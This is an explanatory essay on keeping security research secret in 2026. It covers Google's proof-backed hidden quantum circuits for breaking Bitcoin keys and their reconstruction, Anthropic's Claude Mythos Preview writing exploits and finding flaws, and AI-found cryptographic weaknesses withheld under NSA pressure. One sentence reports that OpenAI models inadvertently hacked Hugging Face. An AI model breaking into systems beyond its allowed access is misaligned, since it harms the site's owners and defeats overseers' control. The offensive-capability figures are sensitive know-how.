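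## Google's hidden quantum circuits, March to June 2026

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography used to sign Bitcoin payments, protect web traffic and check electronic passports. On 31 March 2026, Google's quantum-computing group, Google Quantum AI, announced a way for a future quantum computer to break it with far fewer resources. Google published the size of its design and a proof that it existed, but not the design itself. This work is separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that December.

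### The announced figures

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Physical qubits are prone to frequent errors, so a long calculation needs logical qubits, each of which combines hundreds of physical qubits to correct errors. The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes many resources to carry out reliably. Designers can often reduce the number of qubits by using more gates, or the reverse.

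Google had two circuits for working out a Bitcoin user's private key from the public one. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs needed far more qubits, gates or both. According to Babbush and colleagues, the most compact needed about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates, while the fastest needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits.

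Google's researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a Bitcoin key in 18 to 23 minutes. It could do half the work before it knew which key to attack, which would leave about nine minutes for the rest. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect the money before the payment was recorded.

No existing machine could run either circuit. The record as of July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff (2026) in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

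### What the proof established

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red pen and a green pen that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you and asks whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend believes that the pens differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

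Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test inputs, and checks both the answers and the circuit's size. Other software then produced a short proof, which anyone could check, that some circuit had passed. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not easily choose inputs that favored its circuit.

If the circuit had been wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would have been at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10³⁹. It could still be wrong on a smaller share of inputs, but the attack tolerates a few errors.

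The proof covered the most demanding step of the attack. A full attack repeats this step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is 28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million), or about 81 million gates, which is within the announced 90 million. The estimates of physical qubits and running time also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof did not cover.

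Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, wrote that he had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way.

### Google's reasons

The team had previously published its improvements in full, including those for attacks on RSA. Babbush and colleagues argued that the risk of someone using a detailed design had since grown too large. But they still wanted to publish the resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate them may put off moving to post-quantum cryptography.

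They also feared that an unsupported estimate could do harm. Cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so a false alarm about their security can reduce their value. A proof would let sceptics check the estimate without seeing the circuits.

Gidney, who designed the circuits, had intended to publish them. He describes the proof as a compromise after other people questioned whether publishing them was wise. He thought there was a chance of between 10 and 50 per cent that a quantum computer able to break such cryptography would be built within years. If that happened, some companies, particularly hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time.

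Some bitcoins cannot be moved to safety. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million are both dormant and vulnerable, and many of their owners may have lost the keys needed to transfer them. Google might therefore never publish if it waited until every coin was safe.

### The forged proof

On 2 April, Simon (2026) asked a mailing list of cryptographers, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, whether anyone had independently reviewed the claim. Marin Ivezic, a quantum-security consultant, replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim.

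About two weeks later, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits showed otherwise. He found bugs in Google's checking program and used them to forge a proof of a circuit better than either of Google's. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the figures for the step the proofs cover.

| Measure | Google, fewest qubits | Google, fewest gates | Forged proof |
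|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 0 |
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

The forged circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but one bug stopped the program from counting them. Another bug let the circuit erase information in a way a real quantum computer cannot. Google's unpatched software accepted the result, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was a forgery.

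Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April, two days before Trail of Bits published its account. As Ryan stressed, the forgery did not cast doubt on Google's circuits. But for about two weeks, no one could have used the original proof to tell a real circuit from a fake one, so anyone who believed the claim was trusting Babbush and colleagues.

Ryan concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require readers to trust programming languages, compilers and the people who write the proof software, rather than scientists. He also said he could find the bugs only because Google had been open about that software.

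### Schrottenloher's circuits

On 1 June, 62 days after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits with nearly the same costs, together with code that anyone could run. (Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, which does not fit these dates.)

The table gives the published figures for the main step and the resulting total for the whole attack, which needs 16 more qubits than the main step. Google's figures are upper limits it proved, so its actual circuits may be slightly smaller.

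| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates, main step | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's versions use about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 10 per cent fewer gates. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs and found a failure rate comparable to Google's. He declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy at length, saying only that he was following earlier researchers who had made their results fully reproducible.

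Gidney congratulated him the same day and confirmed that the key ideas matched, although some details differed.

### Gidney's case against secrecy

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. His team had revealed the key technique about four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Quantum circuits share many components, so an improvement to one often improves others. To keep one circuit secret, a team therefore also has to withhold related techniques, including some with harmless uses.

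This explains why the secret was so weak, but it is not an objection to zero-knowledge proofs in general. A team that decided on secrecy earlier could also hold back its related papers, though this would harm science more.

His other arguments apply more widely. One is that an announcement attracts rivals, who learn from it that a solution exists. To illustrate how much this can help, he recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Aaronson had predicted in early April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew there was one. One of his readers pointed to the rapid reconstruction of the ROCA attack in 2017.

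Google's announcement revealed more than most. Unlike the critics of DES, Google's readers knew which problem the hidden circuits solved. They also knew how many qubits and gates the circuits used, so they could compare their own attempts with Google's. Trail of Bits later used those totals as targets for its own circuits, as it explains in *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1*.

It is less clear how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. He was already an expert on the problem and had co-written the design that needed about 1,100 qubits, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). He might have noticed the useful technique in the team's earlier paper anyway. But he set out to match Google's results and used its published outline of the attack, so the announcement gave him at least some help.

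Gidney's last argument is that criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to pressure for the secret. Once a suitable quantum computer existed, he writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that only you knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. That danger is remote while nobody has such a machine, and it comes from announcing that you have the secret, with or without a proof.

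He concluded that the benefits of this kind of proof were negligible and its costs many, and wrote, "We should just publish openly."

### What open competitions achieved

Gidney mentioned that other people were setting up a public challenge as a direct result of Google's paper. In one such competition, ECDSA.Fail, more than 100 people and their AI agents improved circuits for the same step and published each advance for others to build on. They tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates.

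Google's best score by that measure was 2.99 billion. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that the competitors started at 10.75 billion and reached 1.50 billion by 26 July. The competitors later reached 1.26 billion, with 1,321 qubits and fewer than a million gates.

These scores exaggerate the lead over Google because the competition set a slightly easier task. When Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit for use in a full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Both figures are still below Google's, but the adapted circuit's score is about 35 per cent lower than Google's rather than 50 per cent.

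Competitors could also make tiny changes to a circuit until it drew favourable test inputs, so passing the tests did not prove that it worked equally well on others. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), compared three circuits on 100,000 fresh inputs. The repaired circuits again needed fewer resources than Google's and Schrottenloher's low-gate versions. The paper does not claim a strict improvement, because the teams counted resources and tested correctness differently.

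In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an 893-qubit circuit that stays within Google's published gate limit and uses 24 per cent fewer qubits than Google's most compact version.

Researchers at Harvard and Anthropic had language models propose circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked them. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that in seven tasks the results needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best known designs. In the eighth, the models found a better trade-off for an arithmetic step that attacks on elliptic curves also use. Such methods could make it harder to keep a circuit secret, because they mainly need a published target and an automatic checker.

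### What the two months were worth

The proof let Google warn defenders immediately. Banks, software companies and cryptocurrency developers can start replacing their cryptography without the circuits, so the proof was much better for them than silence. But publishing everything would have given them the same figures on the same day. The argument for a proof instead of open publication therefore depends on what attackers lost by not having the circuits.

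Would-be attackers lost very little during the 62 days the circuits were hidden, since nobody had a machine that could run them. To protect anyone directly, the secret would have had to last until such a machine existed, and even then it would have protected only people who had not yet changed their cryptography. Two months is less than 5 per cent of the time from the announcement to the end of 2029, Google's target year for changing its own cryptography, and other organisations may take longer. A draft from the US standards agency NIST, which Long and colleagues cite, would allow vulnerable algorithms until 2035.

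The circuits were also only part of what an attacker would need, and withholding them did not slow Caltech's work on another part, error correction. In the same week as Google's announcement, a Caltech group openly published a way to correct errors with far fewer physical qubits. Aaronson wrote that about 25,000 might be enough to attack Bitcoin signatures, whereas estimates a year earlier had been in the millions. He guessed that the two results together might bring such attacks forward by about a year.

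The competitions provide a better argument for withholding. Within eight weeks of Schrottenloher's paper, people working in public had halved Google's score. If Google had published its circuits in March, they might have started two months earlier, and attacks might now need even fewer resources. Defenders can see these improvements too, but they cannot replace their systems as quickly as competitors can improve a circuit. However, Google's announcement helped attract the competitors.

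Experts had disagreed about the policy from the start. Aaronson at first compared Google to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing. On the mailing list, Jeffrey Burdges argued that a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce such a result. He thought the proof served mainly to generate publicity and gain time to finish other papers.

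Ivezic had defended the proof in April, but by June he agreed with Gidney. He argued that security teams could plan with more confidence once anybody could inspect and test a circuit. This is a benefit, especially after the forgery, though a team that already trusted Google's estimate did not need to wait for such a circuit.

Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to follow their example, but two months later their Google colleague Gidney recommended the opposite. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, another co-author of the Google paper, expected more secrecy. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes him as saying, "From now on, assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored." By September he was also a co-author of the ECDSA.Fail paper, which published its circuits in full so that people could judge the risk and change their cryptography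 in time.

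## Flaws found by AI and held back, April to December 2026

One week after Google announced its hidden circuits, Anthropic announced an AI model it would not release to the public and thousands of software flaws it would not yet describe. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were also withholding mathematical weaknesses in cryptography, which a patch cannot fix.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted them to start securing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

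In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how well Mythos Preview and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could write exploits for already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so attacking an ordinary copy of the browser would have been harder. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

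Mythos Preview also found flaws that people had missed for decades. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic ran the search that found it a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details under its rules for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's own checks caused part of the delay. To avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers, it hired security contractors to confirm each severe flaw by hand before reporting it. By the time of the announcement, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic still had thousands of severe flaws to work through, so some software makers had probably not yet heard about flaws in their own products.

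The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of AI companies, objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. Carlini and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that the secrecy made some claims "difficult to verify". Anthropic had hired the contractors and chosen which flaws to describe. Outsiders could examine the few flaws that already had patches, such as the one in OpenBSD and three in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Those examples are good evidence that the model can find flaws experts had missed, but not that there were thousands more.

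### How a cryptographic commitment works

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to 15 documents so that people could check some of the claims later. A commitment is a short fingerprint that anyone who has the file can compute using a public formula. Once the owner releases the file, readers can compute its fingerprint and see whether it matches the one published earlier. The Megamos researchers used the same method to prove that they had written their paper by 2013.

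Anthropic used a formula called SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into a 224-bit string, called a fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint. Anthropic also cannot swap in a different file later, because finding two files with the same fingerprint would take about 2¹¹² tries, or roughly 5 × 10³³, which is far beyond any computer.

A fingerprint hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If a researcher published the fingerprint of a file containing just "yes" or "no", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched. A full report on a software flaw is too long and detailed to guess this way.

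A commitment, though, proves nothing about a file's contents until the owner releases the file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Google's zero-knowledge proof was designed to prove more, by letting outsiders check that a secret circuit had passed certain tests. Anthropic could use its fingerprints to answer the AI Now Institute only after releasing the documents, and then only for 15 documents, though it claimed to have found thousands of flaws.

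Anthropic promised to replace each fingerprint with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. Because the deadline ran from the report rather than the discovery, a flaw still waiting for a contractor to check it had no deadline.

In mid-July Anthropic's page still listed all 15 fingerprints. The company had probably not missed any deadline, because the team had been testing the model for only about a month before the announcement.

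### How long the restriction protected people

Mythos Preview also threatened the usual practice of temporarily withholding details after a patch comes out. Given only a flaw's public catalogue number and the patch, the model could write a working exploit by itself. In one case this took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Once attackers have such a model, withholding details will give users only about a day to install the patch. In 2025, React2Shell's finders had already gained only about 30 hours by withholding details.

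The restriction on the model therefore mattered more than the secrecy about any single flaw. Anthropic loosened that restriction after four and a half months. On 21 August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it made the model's successor available in its security product and said that partners' defence tools would follow. It also launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, much of which small teams and volunteers maintain.

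OpenAI was only months behind Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July, about three months after Anthropic's announcement. On 1 September, 147 days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

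These dates suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted roughly three to five months. This estimate is rough because a break-in is not a controlled test and OpenAI defined the "critical" level itself. The public had to wait longer, since OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. In October, the best open-weight model for cyber work matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it may not have matched Mythos Preview itself.

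### Attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic was much more open about attacks that did not threaten anything in use. On 28 July it published two such attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key.

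The company's reason for both was that they did not affect any production system. HAWK was a candidate that NIST was still evaluating. The model attacked AES-128, which scrambles data in ten rounds, but the attack works on only seven. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* describes the immediate risk as minimal and reports that the model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours.

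Publishing such attacks early can prevent harm, because cryptographers can reject or repair a weak candidate before anyone depends on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was just moving to new algorithms, unless AI undermined all the hard problems cryptography relies on.

Publication also makes the claims easier to check. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is harder to check because it is a theoretical speed-up. Experts would still need to confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right statement.

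On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides information in regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These results seem riskier to publish than the HAWK attack, because NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on lattices. But outside cryptographers judged the new attack impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Anthropic probably published the results for a reason similar to the one it gave in July. Organisations planning to replace their cryptography also have a strong interest in learning about any weakness in the replacement before they install it.

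### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

The lattice results came out amid rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with major implications for encryption. Two days later, the US government issued a warning about a different issue.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Together with the danger from quantum computers, it said, these discoveries were "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

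The two statements can both be true, though many readers found them hard to reconcile. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they have the means. Such messages are at risk even if nobody can decrypt them for years, and changing the encryption later does not protect copies already collected. To protect them, a secret decryption method has to stay secret for as long as their contents are sensitive. The NSA also pointed out that some equipment has built-in cryptography that its owners may be unable to update.

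Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported a faster move that day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned moves to those standards, starting with the most critical systems. It also planned to issue a new timetable that would retire vulnerable algorithms before 2035, the deadline in its previous draft. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement of confidence appears to concern only the published lattice work.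 NIST did not say whether it had assessed discoveries that companies had disclosed privately.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves and announced their separate discoveries, but withheld the methods, the exact dates and the names of the algorithms. They had found the flaws while testing unreleased models, and said the flaws were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

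The companies have not set a date for publishing the details, whereas Anthropic set a deadline for its 15 documents. The difference makes sense because these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to replace the affected algorithms, which takes much longer than installing a patch. A weakness also does not necessarily lead to a practical attack, as differential cryptanalysis of DES showed.

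Rivals could learn less from the statement than from Google's announcement in March, in which Google had named the problem its circuits solved. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say where to look, but they did reveal that something was wrong, which GCHQ and IBM had not done in the 1970s.

### What two discoveries show about rediscovery

Two companies each found weaknesses of this kind within "recent months", which suggests that such discoveries do not depend on one exceptional team. Both were testing new models, and other developers may build models that can do the same. The Linux developers' experience also suggests that people using similar AI tools often find the same flaws.

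But the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, this is a case of rediscovery, and another laboratory with a comparable model might well repeat it. If they found different ones, nobody is known to have rediscovered either company's findings, but there were more weaknesses for an adversary to find. Outsiders also have only the companies' word that the discoveries were separate. If someone at one company had heard a rumour of the other's success, the second discovery would partly be a reconstruction.

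The secret dates matter because the time between the two companies' discoveries of the same weakness would give a very rough first estimate of how soon others might find it. If the discoveries were one month apart, a constant rate would suggest about 12 rediscoveries a year, and the chance that nobody else finds the weakness in the next six months would be e^(−12 × 0.5), or about 0.25 per cent. If they were four months apart, the rate would be about three a year and the chance e^(−3 × 0.5), or about 22 per cent.

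These two chances differ about ninetyfold, although both gaps are consistent with what the companies have said. Either way, a single gap is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, and few laboratories have models as capable as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The true chance that the secret lasts six months could be much higher than either figure.

If each company had published a fingerprint of its findings (a cryptographic commitment) on the day it made them, it could later prove that it had them by that date. The joint statement contains no fingerprints. However, publishing an unexplained fingerprint in the summer would have hinted that the company's cryptography team had found something.

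### Guesses about the algorithms

By 4 December experts were publicly suggesting which algorithms were affected. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and cybersecurity, collected several of their comments in an article. Some were inferring from public documents, and others were repeating what they had heard in briefings or from people they trusted. When he updated the article on 7 December, no official statement had named an algorithm, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed any of the suggestions.

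The companies have a good reason not to correct wrong guesses. Each denial would narrow the search, as Ptacek's apology did for the DNS flaw. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak, so the experts best able to calm an unfounded fear can't do so.

Withholding details also harms defenders. In March, owners of vulnerable systems could use Google's estimates to judge how urgently to act, but in December they had only general advice to hurry. Soghoian fears that panicked organisations will rush the change without enough testing, which would cost more and could disable important systems. Investors also had little information. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, the kind of harm Google's researchers had feared an unsupported claim could cause.

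On 5 December an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained". This fits the public statements, but it does not help the owner of a particular system decide what to replace first.

### The NSA's role and its proposed limits

Most of what the public knows about the months before the warning comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. The fullest account of the NSA's plans is a Reuters story of 6 December, which The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The story cites earlier reports by The Information and The New York Times.

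| Published | Outlet | What its sources said |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information | OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs |
| 3 December | The New York Times | OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's behest |
| 6 December | Axios (VandeHei) | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported unexpectedly fast progress to the government |
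| 6 December | Reuters (in The Jerusalem Post) | Google had paused too, and the NSA was considering strict rules for such research |

According to VandeHei, Anthropic and OpenAI had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In their public statement, they said only that they had found weaknesses. VandeHei also reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

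The accounts of the pause differ slightly. VandeHei writes that the government asked the companies to stop and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Two people told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had slowed almost to a stop in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been paused since October. Soghoian says the NSA imposed a shutdown, a stronger claim than Reuters made. If the October date is right, Anthropic published its lattice results during the pause, perhaps because it had already finished the work.

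A pause could keep the withheld findings secret for longer, because the American laboratories most likely to rediscover them would have stopped looking, though it would not stop laboratories elsewhere. It would also make future evidence harder to interpret, since a long period without a public rediscovery might only mean that the most capable teams had stopped trying.

The two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering three rules for AI companies:

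- Staff who do sensitive cryptographic research would need US security clearances.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

The first look resembles the voluntary review of papers that the NSA tried in the early 1980s. Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do secret work for them, but they have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

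The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI referred the agency to the joint statement, in which the companies had announced safeguards against customers developing new attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when".

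## Counting the outcomes across the cases

The NSA's reported pause on cryptographic research makes most sense if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found can stay secret until users have replaced the affected algorithms. In earlier cases, withheld details stayed secret for between 30 hours and 16 years.

The table covers cases where a known holder deliberately withheld something others needed to repeat, use or check a particular result, and where public records show what happened to it. Time is measured from the announcement, or from the discovery if there was no announcement, except for Megamos, where it is measured from the court order. A case has two labels if two outcomes both contributed or if the evidence is not enough to choose between them. If outsiders published an equivalent first, later publication by the holder does not count.

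| Field | Withheld detail | Start | First public equivalent | Time bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | GCHQ: idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Rediscovery |
| Cryptography | GCHQ: factoring method | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Rediscovery |
| Cryptography | GCHQ: key agreement | 21 January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | Rediscovery |
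| Cryptography | IBM: differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Rediscovery |
| Cryptography | RC4 cipher | 1987 | September 1994 | 7 years | Leak or reconstruction |
| Cryptography | Merkle's paper | Not dated | July 1989 | Unknown | Leak |
| Cryptography | Google's quantum circuits | 31 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 62 days | Reconstruction |
| Cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI: weaknesses | 5 December 2026 | None | – | Still secret |
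| Computer security | DNS flaw | 8 July 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 13 days | Reconstruction and leak |
| Computer security | Forged certificate: method | 30 December 2008 | 11 March 2009 | 71 days | Published by owners; obsolescence |
| Computer security | Megamos paper | 25 June 2013 | 12 August 2015 | 25 months | Published by owners |
| Computer security | Meltdown and Spectre | April 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 8 to 9 months | Published by owners; rediscovery |
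| Computer security | ROCA attack | 16 October 2017 | 30 October 2017 | 14 days | Published by owners; reconstruction |
| Computer security | React2Shell exploit | 3 December 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 30 hours | Reconstruction |
| Virology and toxins | H5N1: Kawaoka's details | 20 December 2011 | 2 May 2012 | 134 days | Published by owners |
| Virology and toxins | H5N1: Fouchier's details | 20 December 2011 | 22 June 2012 | 185 days | Published by owners |
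| Virology and toxins | Botulinum toxin sequence | October 2013 | December 2014 | 14 months | Reconstruction; obsolescence |
| Virology and toxins | Microsoft: toxin data and code | 2 October 2025 | None | – | Still secret |
| Machine learning | GPT-2: full model | 14 February 2019 | 22 August 2019 | 189 days | Reconstruction |
| Machine learning | Grover: larger models | 2019 | Not dated | Several months | Published by owners |
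| Machine learning | DialoGPT: last piece of code | 2019 | Not dated | Unknown | Reconstruction |
| Machine learning | GPT-3: weights | May 2020 | May 2022 | 23 months | Reconstruction |
| Machine learning | Stable Diffusion: weights | 2022 | 2022 | 12 days | Leak |
| Machine learning | LLaMA: weights | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Leak |
| Machine learning | GPT-4: size and training | March 2023 | By August 2024 | Up to 17 months | Obsolescence; still secret |
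| Machine learning | GPT-3.5 Turbo: one figure | 11 March 2024 | 14 March 2024 | 3 days | Rediscovery |
| Machine learning | AlphaFold 3: code and weights | 8 May 2024 | Early September 2024 | About 4 months | Reconstruction |
| Machine learning | o1: reasoning and method | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Reconstruction and rediscovery |
| Machine learning | Claude Mythos Preview: model | 7 April 2026 | None confirmed | – | Still secret |
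| Machine learning | Anthropic: evidence shown to METR | November 2026 | None | – | Still secret |

The rule excludes RAND's stockpile of exploits and the public bug reports because they are large collections rather than single cases. It excludes the delays to the GPT-3 and Gopher papers because only the companies know how much of each delay was deliberate. Davida's encryption device is excluded because the end of the secrecy order does not show when the details came out. The 15 documents that Anthropic fingerprinted are excluded because their deadline fell after the last check in mid-July.

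### The counts

Eight of the 30 cases have two labels, which makes 38 labels in all.

| Outcome | Cases with only this label | Cases with this and another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Independent rediscovery | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Published by owners | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Leak | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Still secret | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Obsolescence | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In 20 of the 30 cases, the omitted detail was rediscovered, reconstructed or leaked. In just five cases, the owners published the detail and none of these happened.

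Twenty-three cases have a usable interval.

| Field | Cases | Timed | Shortest | Longest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 8 | 6 | 62 days | 16 years | Nearly 5 years |
| Computer security | 6 | 6 | 30 hours | 25 months | About 6 weeks |
| Virology and toxins | 4 | 3 | 134 days | 14 months | 185 days |
| Machine learning | 12 | 8 | 3 days | 23 months | About 4 months |
| All | 30 | 23 | 30 hours | 16 years | 185 days |

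These cases are famous ones, so the counts do not estimate general rates. For example, 11 reconstructions in 30 cases do not mean that a newly withheld method has a 37 per cent chance of being reconstructed. The cases are also not independent, since three come from GCHQ and both H5N1 cases resulted from one board's advice. Counting GCHQ once, by its oldest secret, would raise the cryptography median to about six years and eight months.

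### Why the table makes secrets look fragile

A method that stays secret leaves no public record. Suppose laboratories withhold 100 methods, and outsiders never learn that 80 of them exist. Outsiders do learn of the other 20, and 18 of those become public. Anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that 90 per cent of withheld methods become public, when the true figure is 18 per cent. This is survivorship bias, except that the sample is missing the secrets that survived.

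The medians have a milder form of the same problem, because they exclude details that are still secret. Microsoft's toxin data had been restricted for 14 months by early December 2026, about as long as the longest finished case in that field. Including it as "at least 14 months" would raise the median for virology and toxins from about six months (185 days) to about ten months.

The sample is also biased toward famous cases, because journalists and historians have more reason to write about a model that leaked within a week than about a paragraph that an author cut and nobody missed. In some cases, including Anthropic and OpenAI's, outsiders cannot measure time from the discovery because the holders have not said when it happened.

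The errors do not all run in the same direction. Some of the intervals overstate the protection because they do not end when a spy agency finds an equivalent and keeps it secret. But the table also leaves out cases where secrecy worked, which is probably the larger problem for anyone using it to argue that secrecy is futile.

### How often scientists find the same thing

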